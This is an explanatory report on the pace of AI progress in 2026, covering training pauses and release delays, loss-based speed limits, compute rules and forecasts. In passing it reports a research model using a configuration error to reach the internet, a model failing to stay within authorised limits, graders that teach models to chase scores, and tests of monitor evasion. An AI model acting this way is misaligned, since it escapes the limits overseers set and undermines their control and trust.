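OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so if these agents can double the pace of progress, the company's progress should have sped up a second time. Nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up at each company. But OpenAI may have started using agents on a large scale too recently for the effect to appear in its released models, and no outside group has published a comparable study of its unreleased ones.

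## Deliberate delays and models kept inside the companies

A company can hold back a finished model, or it can pause training. Holding back a finished model delays only what the public sees. Researchers can still use the model and start on the next one, so capability inside the company keeps rising. Pausing training interrupts part of that improvement, although work on new methods can continue.

Holding models back doesn't necessarily lengthen the time between releases. If a company finishes a model every ten months and always waits four months before releasing it, customers still get a new model every ten months. The interval changes only when the wait changes. A company that lengthens its wait from one month to four has one 13-month interval, then returns to ten-month intervals.

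### The delays of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it stopped "deployment-focused" RL training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI's statement refers to RL training and internal use of the models, so pretraining may have continued throughout.

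The two pauses total about 25 days. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped for that long, the company would have lost only about one ECI point, at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. An October release would have come 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra, so shelving the model lengthened the wait by roughly two and a half to seven weeks. Customers who buy from several companies hardly noticed, because Anthropic and Google released new flagships in the meantime, never more than four weeks apart.

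Anthropic paused some of its riskier RL environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its longest delay was to Claude Mythos. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches article critical of the company, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

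That delay could have made progress look much slower in the public record. The 12-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 took ten months. If Anthropic already had a model as good as Fable 5 in February, the public could have had the same gain after six months. The delay therefore added at most four months, and less if Anthropic improved the model while it waited.

Limited first access usually costs less time. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only 13 days before everyone else.

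On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay. The company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could strengthen security and alignment first. If Anthropic doesn't make up the time, a ten-month cycle would lengthen to about eleven and a half months.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check this, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the autumn.

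### How far ahead the unreleased models are

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts of the company's models since 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the charts include three models Anthropic had not released, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic sells. METR had also relied on unreleased models when it concluded that Anthropic had sped up.

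The August model had therefore been unavailable to customers for at least three months. If capabilities improve by 14 points a year, a four-month delay leaves public models almost 5 points behind the companies' internal ones. At 29 points a year, the recent trend on Anthropic's own index, the gap is almost 10 points. Faster progress can therefore widen the gap even if companies wait no longer than before to release their models.

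A model may also go unreleased because it was an experiment, costs too much to run, or was replaced by a better model before launch. The charts are good evidence that Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones, but they don't show how much of the gap is due to caution.

OpenAI has an unreleased model too. It appears in a chart that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November as part of a proposal to slow the whole industry.

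### Training loss as a speed limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare their models by pretraining loss:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in a test text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss means better prediction. If the published figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity.

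Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February, at a rate of 0.156 a year. GPT-5.5, released in April, had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's 0.876. At the new rate, the loss would fall from that level to 0.70 around June 2027, instead of taking eight years at the old rate.

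A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress, because OpenAI's models improved greatly in earlier years while their loss hardly changed. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's reply, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
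| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more RL, where a faulty grader can teach a model to chase scores.

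The recent fall in loss may be partly an artefact. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of text from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code like it could score better without predicting other text any better. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from the measurement, but thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this and takes the chart as further evidence that progress is speeding up. He also infers from it that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done on models after pretraining. If so, the chart shows that pretraining has begun to contribute again, which is a real change but a narrower one than a general speed-up.

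Comparing companies would also be difficult, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this wouldn't be hard. Pachocki himself points out that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, according to Mint's *Explained*. Near that minimum, a small fall in loss could bring a large gain in capability, so limits set at equal intervals of loss would allow larger and larger gains in capability.

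Developers could also cheat a limit on how low a model's pre-training loss may go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down.

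### What other proposals would have to measure

In September, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In the same essay he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and named METR as a suitable one, according to ETV Bharat. Such evaluators could check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down.

Amodei's November essay adds a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. To check Anthropic's compliance, an evaluator would have to know which model researchers were using and for what, because the company exempts safety and security work and decides for itself what qualifies.

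The AI Futures Project has proposed several stricter rules. The table lists them along with Pachocki's, and draws on *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which describes what a regulator would need to observe.

| Rule | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all compute serving customers | Whether any compute trains or improves models |
| At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company classifies its compute |
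| AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Which model researchers use |
| No more than a 1% risk of catastrophe per company each month | The risk itself, as judged by outside assessors |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Loss on a shared text, adjusted for differences in tokens |

Compute is easier to measure than risk, but a limit on the compute used in a single training run would miss much of the recent progress. Better methods let a company improve its models while staying below such a limit. Sam McCandlish has said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, which is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

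Zach Stein-Perlman describes another weakness of a limit on finished models in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, and a company could use them all at once when it ended. He would rather cap compute or make companies wait before deploying models. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests after RL, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a delay before companies use new models internally.

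### How much a cut in research compute would slow progress

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a formal model of slowing down. In it, the pace of capability is

pace = *φ* × √(*xK*)

where *K* is a company's total compute, *x* is the share it uses for capability research, and *φ* is how productive research is with the company's current best AI. Halving *x* multiplies the pace by √½, or 0.71, so progress slows by 29%.

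*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a future period that begins with an AI able to automate software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts at almost all intellectual work. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research. Slowing down extends it to 22.1 months, less than the 25.5 months that a steady 29% slowdown would give. The delay is shorter because total compute doubles every six months whether or not the company slows down, so a slower company has more compute by the time it reaches each stage.

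| Share of compute for capability research | Initial pace compared with full speed | Months for the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18 |
| 25% | 71% | 22 |
| 5% | 32% | 33 |
| 0.06% | 3% | 69 |

The 5% row applies Gan's formula to the AI Futures Project's rule on shares of compute, which leaves 5% of compute for capability research. The last row corresponds to the 69 months that Gan finds best for three companies acting together, which under the formula would require them to give up almost all capability research.

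A one-time cut in the share of compute spent on research hardly changes the interval between generations in the long run. A company that halves this share has the research compute it would otherwise have had six months earlier, so it never falls more than six months behind its old schedule. If generations would have arrived every ten months at full speed, the next three would take about 12.9, 11.4 and 10.8 months. The interval would lengthen permanently only if research compute grew more slowly, which Whitfill and colleagues' model also implies.

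Short pauses matter even less. In the same model, a one-month halt at the start of a ten-month step delays the end of the step by about 17 days, because the company resumes with more compute.

All of these results depend on assumptions that Gan didn't estimate from data. Gan assumes a power of one half, but with a power of 1, halving research compute would at first halve the pace. The 18 months, and the 75% risk of catastrophe behind the 69-month figure, are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that compute grows equally fast during a slowdown, although a company with weaker models might earn less and buy fewer chips. The model leaves out data shortages, the time needed for testing, and the store of unused methods that worries Stein-Perlman. It also starts from a more capable AI than today's, so the ten-month examples show how the mechanism works and aren't forecasts for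 the next few releases.

### Rivals and voluntary limits

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. The median lead on the ECI has lasted about seven weeks, so even a six-week delay can be enough to lose first place. In Gan's model of competing companies, one company's restraint lowers risk much less than a rule that binds everyone does, because its rivals slow down only partly.

The US government hasn't imposed such a rule. Donald Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, and Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed that month, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed, so Gan expects it won't slow the race. Amodei regards his proposals for legislation as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on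 stricter state laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Governments face the same problem with foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer of those ideas left to use as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A leading country could therefore pause alone for a few months and stay ahead, but not indefinitely.

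The longer both countries pause AI development, the faster inspectors would have to detect cheating. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes can advance faster than it could have at the start. After a two-year pause, the country that was behind could catch up in less than six months.

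## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027. Others don't expect AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical job until about 2050. These are different events, but the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Over the past 18 months, most forecasts of AI capability were too slow, although the scenario *AI 2027* was too fast for much of that time.

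### Three ways to forecast the pace

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend, assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue to drive it. If the ECI follows a straight line, every 12-point gain takes the same amount of time. The forecast depends heavily on the first year of data used to fit the trend. For example, growing from a time horizon of 16 hours, METR's minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, to 167 hours, a working month, would take 22 months at the doubling time for models since 2019 but 10 months at the doubling time for models since 2024.

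Sudden jumps, such as the one Epoch AI found with reasoning models, make a trend harder to extend. A forecaster who draws a single line through old and new models counts the jump as part of the yearly rate, and so assumes similar jumps will continue, which they may not.

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to using METR's trend at all. He notes that a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or limit resources. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them in a biased way. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to replace someone for two working days. They are weaker objections to the doubling time, which would stay the same if every horizon were wrong by the same factor.

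Forecasters can also model the causes of progress, such as compute, human researchers and the help they get from AI. In these models, progress can slow when compute grows more slowly, or speed up when AI does more of the research. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published one such model, with only eight parameters, in METR's *Notes*. In his model, 99% of AI research and development is automated by around 2032.

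The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so good at coding that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

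They now prefer to extend coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they estimate how fast the excess over 1 doubles:

*u* = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *u*₀ is today's uplift, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. If AI makes engineers twice as fast today and *d* is six months, the uplift is 3 after six months and 5 after a year. Uplift is closer to the milestone than benchmark scores are, but it relies on estimates of productivity, which people judge badly.

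A survey of experts or of a crowd needs no explicit model, so each person can allow for anything that might matter, including regulation, a financial crisis or a new method. But people usually answer with a date, and readers can't tell from a date how fast they expected AI to improve.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast as in the three years up to GPT-5. Their estimates were for a future in which AI matches top human researchers at various research tasks by 2027.

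The size of a speed-up depends on the baseline. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the best ECI score rose by about 10 points a year, so three times that pace is about 30 points a year, or 12 points every five months. Anthropic's models have recently gained 29 points a year on the company's own index, which is almost exactly that pace if the two scales are comparable. METR calls the same trend a 1.9-fold speed-up because its baseline is a later period, when progress was faster.

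According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens. Many important questions about AI progress are conditional, including what happens if nobody slows down.

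### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. A company would then do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

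They also define "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Their individual estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65%. The forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. It therefore doesn't apply if governments or companies adopt strict limits, as the forecasters want them to.

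The key input is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Combining the measured 1.9-fold speed-up with METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it gives the same result.

Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They kept the model and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. For example, if a model produces 1,000 possible futures and only 40 of them reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, the new forecast comes from those 40.

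They also tried several simpler methods. The table gives the date each one produces for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Model filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
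| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The straight-line method assumes that this skill keeps improving at its recent rate and that automation adds no further acceleration. Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep speeding up its own improvement through better software alone. That assumption is disputed, and the model's predicted date depends on it.

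Six methods mostly agree on 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share much of their data. METR's assessment, the staff's estimates of their productivity and the record of automated work all come from inside Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or staff overrate their productivity, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The February date is the weakest. In the typical simulated future that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Real evidence on whether AI had reached that level is mixed. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the filtered model gave a later date.

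Filtering also can't fix a model that leaves out something important. The group considered why its model had failed to predict the speed-up but reached no firm conclusion. It published quickly and warned that there might be errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main result.

### What a jump would mean for 2027

Part of Anthropic's gain may have been a one-time jump from moving to a larger line of models with Claude Mythos. dprkay expected such a jump, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic's researchers began using the model. With the jump included, dprkay's later trend is 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one.

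On that reading, if Anthropic doesn't make another jump, 2027 would bring about as much progress as 1.6 years at the earlier rate. If METR's trend continues steadily, also without a jump, it would bring as much as 1.9 years. Anthropic's earlier rate was about 15 points a year on its own index, so the two estimates are equivalent to roughly 25 and 29 points a year. A 12-point gain would take about six months at the first rate and five at the second.

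Whether the pace keeps rising matters much more. The speed-up from AI grew from an assumed 1.2-fold in May to an estimated 1.7-fold in November. If it kept growing at that rate, it would double in a year, and 2027 would contain almost three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. If it doubled every six months instead, 2027 would contain between four and five years' worth.

Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that, if METR is right, AI already speeds up research more than he expected and is improving faster than he expected, so he now strongly expects full automation of AI research to come sooner. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute, and he treats METR's findings as only moderate evidence that it would. Early automation could therefore lead to a period of fast but steady progress.

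thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, largely agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He also thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their progress in similar terms.

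### Slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

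The panel's definition of AGI explains some of the gap between its date and 2027. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a superhuman AI researcher needs to excel in only one field. Falling short in a single occupation is therefore enough to delay the panel's date. That date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. Together, the experts' two medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

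The definition still can't easily explain the whole difference. At 14 points a year, the best ECI score would rise by about 336 points between 2026 and 2050, more than nine times the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Anyone who accepts the 2050 median must think that progress will slow greatly, or that ECI points translate poorly into skill at whole occupations. Ramez Naam's data from OpenAI and Google support the second possibility. Naam argues that forecasters built their models before they had data on real work and should now revise those models.

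Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, expect earlier dates. In late July 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for the first general AI system, which has to meet stricter criteria, was October 2032, based on about 1,900. These forecasts also predate METR's assessment, so they don't show how forecasters reacted to it.

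Other forecasters predicted how fast AI would improve. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* gave a median estimate of three years to AGI, but predicted that time horizons would probably grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Toby Ord expects a slowdown from 2027 for much the same reason.

### How past forecasts turned out

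Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Events they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

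In March 2025, Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and the software that lets models act as agents would keep producing progress through 2028. All four have continued to work. But he acknowledges that the capabilities he expected by the end of 2026 if the trend continued were too modest, although some readers had accused him of believing company hype.

Todd's comparison is good evidence that forecasters as a group were too cautious in this period, but weaker evidence about which group to trust next. All the forecasts covered the same stretch of unusually fast progress, so anyone who tended to predict fast progress would have scored well, whatever their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is a reason to suspect that the 2050 median is too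 late.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Todd found that some leaders' six-month predictions took up to three times as long as planned to come true. A similar delay would mean the researcher arrives between March 2028 and late 2030. This is only a rough guide, because Todd's finding comes from much shorter forecasts.

Predictions of a plateau did badly, because the best ECI score has kept rising. In October 2025, when many observers were becoming more pessimistic, Bengio and colleagues judged continued improvement more likely than a plateau. They noted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster at 80,000 Hours, concluded instead that AI was in a slump. He later admitted he was wrong, largely because of Claude Opus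 4.5, as Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*

Some careful forecasters changed direction twice. Ryan Greenblatt had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it hadn't appeared by GPT-5's launch, he lowered his estimated probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that most ways of reaching full automation by then would need a fairly large breakthrough.

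Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat Greenblatt's expectations, and Opus 4.6 did so again. Several surprises in a row are less likely to be chance than one, and he took them as a reason to expect automation sooner, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If METR is right, he was still too cautious. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

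### The record of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a distribution has a long tail of later dates. For example, 2027 can be the most likely year even if there is a 60% chance that the event comes after it.

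In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their scenario's numerical predictions and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data had raised this to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027.

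The average combines very different results. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, notes that AI's boost to research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. AI companies' revenue was then at 80% of the prediction and has since exceeded it.

If METR is right, the weakest part of the forecast has gone from behind schedule to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 is five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that either a very abrupt change happened within a year or at least one estimate is badly wrong.

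The AI Futures Project's own dates have moved in both directions since then.

| Forecast made | Expected date |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 as the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
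| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later largely because the group changed its forecasting model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a significant reason was that the group expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's assessment is evidence against that assumption.

During 2025, other forecasters had also moved their dates later. Malcolm Murray, a risk expert who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, attributed this to growing awareness of how uneven AI's abilities were. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article from January 2026, quotes him.

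Good forecasters should move their dates both earlier and later as the evidence changes, but the size of these moves shows that each forecast was very uncertain. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027 in November, mainly because of one assessment of one company. A second study of similar quality, at OpenAI or Google, could move it by years again.

### Four possible paces

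The next table shows how long a 12-point gain would take at four paces. The figures are arithmetic, not anyone's forecast. The last row assumes a pace that starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year.

| Pace | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Points gained in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 21 months | 21 months | 21 months | 14 |
| 14 points a year | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months | 28 |
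| 29 points a year | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months | 58 |
| 14 points a year, doubling every year | 8 months | 5.5 months | 4 months | 61 |

Seven points a year is roughly the pace before reasoning models, and fourteen is the recent public trend. The third row applies if the best public models start improving as fast as Anthropic's models have on the company's own index.

The bottom row looks much like the recent trend at first. Its first gain takes 8 months instead of 10, and a launch delay of a few weeks could hide much of that difference. The second gain would be much more informative, because it would take about half as long as at a steady 14 points a year, but it would arrive only after almost 14 months.

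A steady gain of 29 points a year would show up sooner and stay ahead of the doubling pace for about 23 months, so a very fast first year would not by itself mean that progress was compounding. Evidence of compounding would be successive gains that each took less time than the one before.
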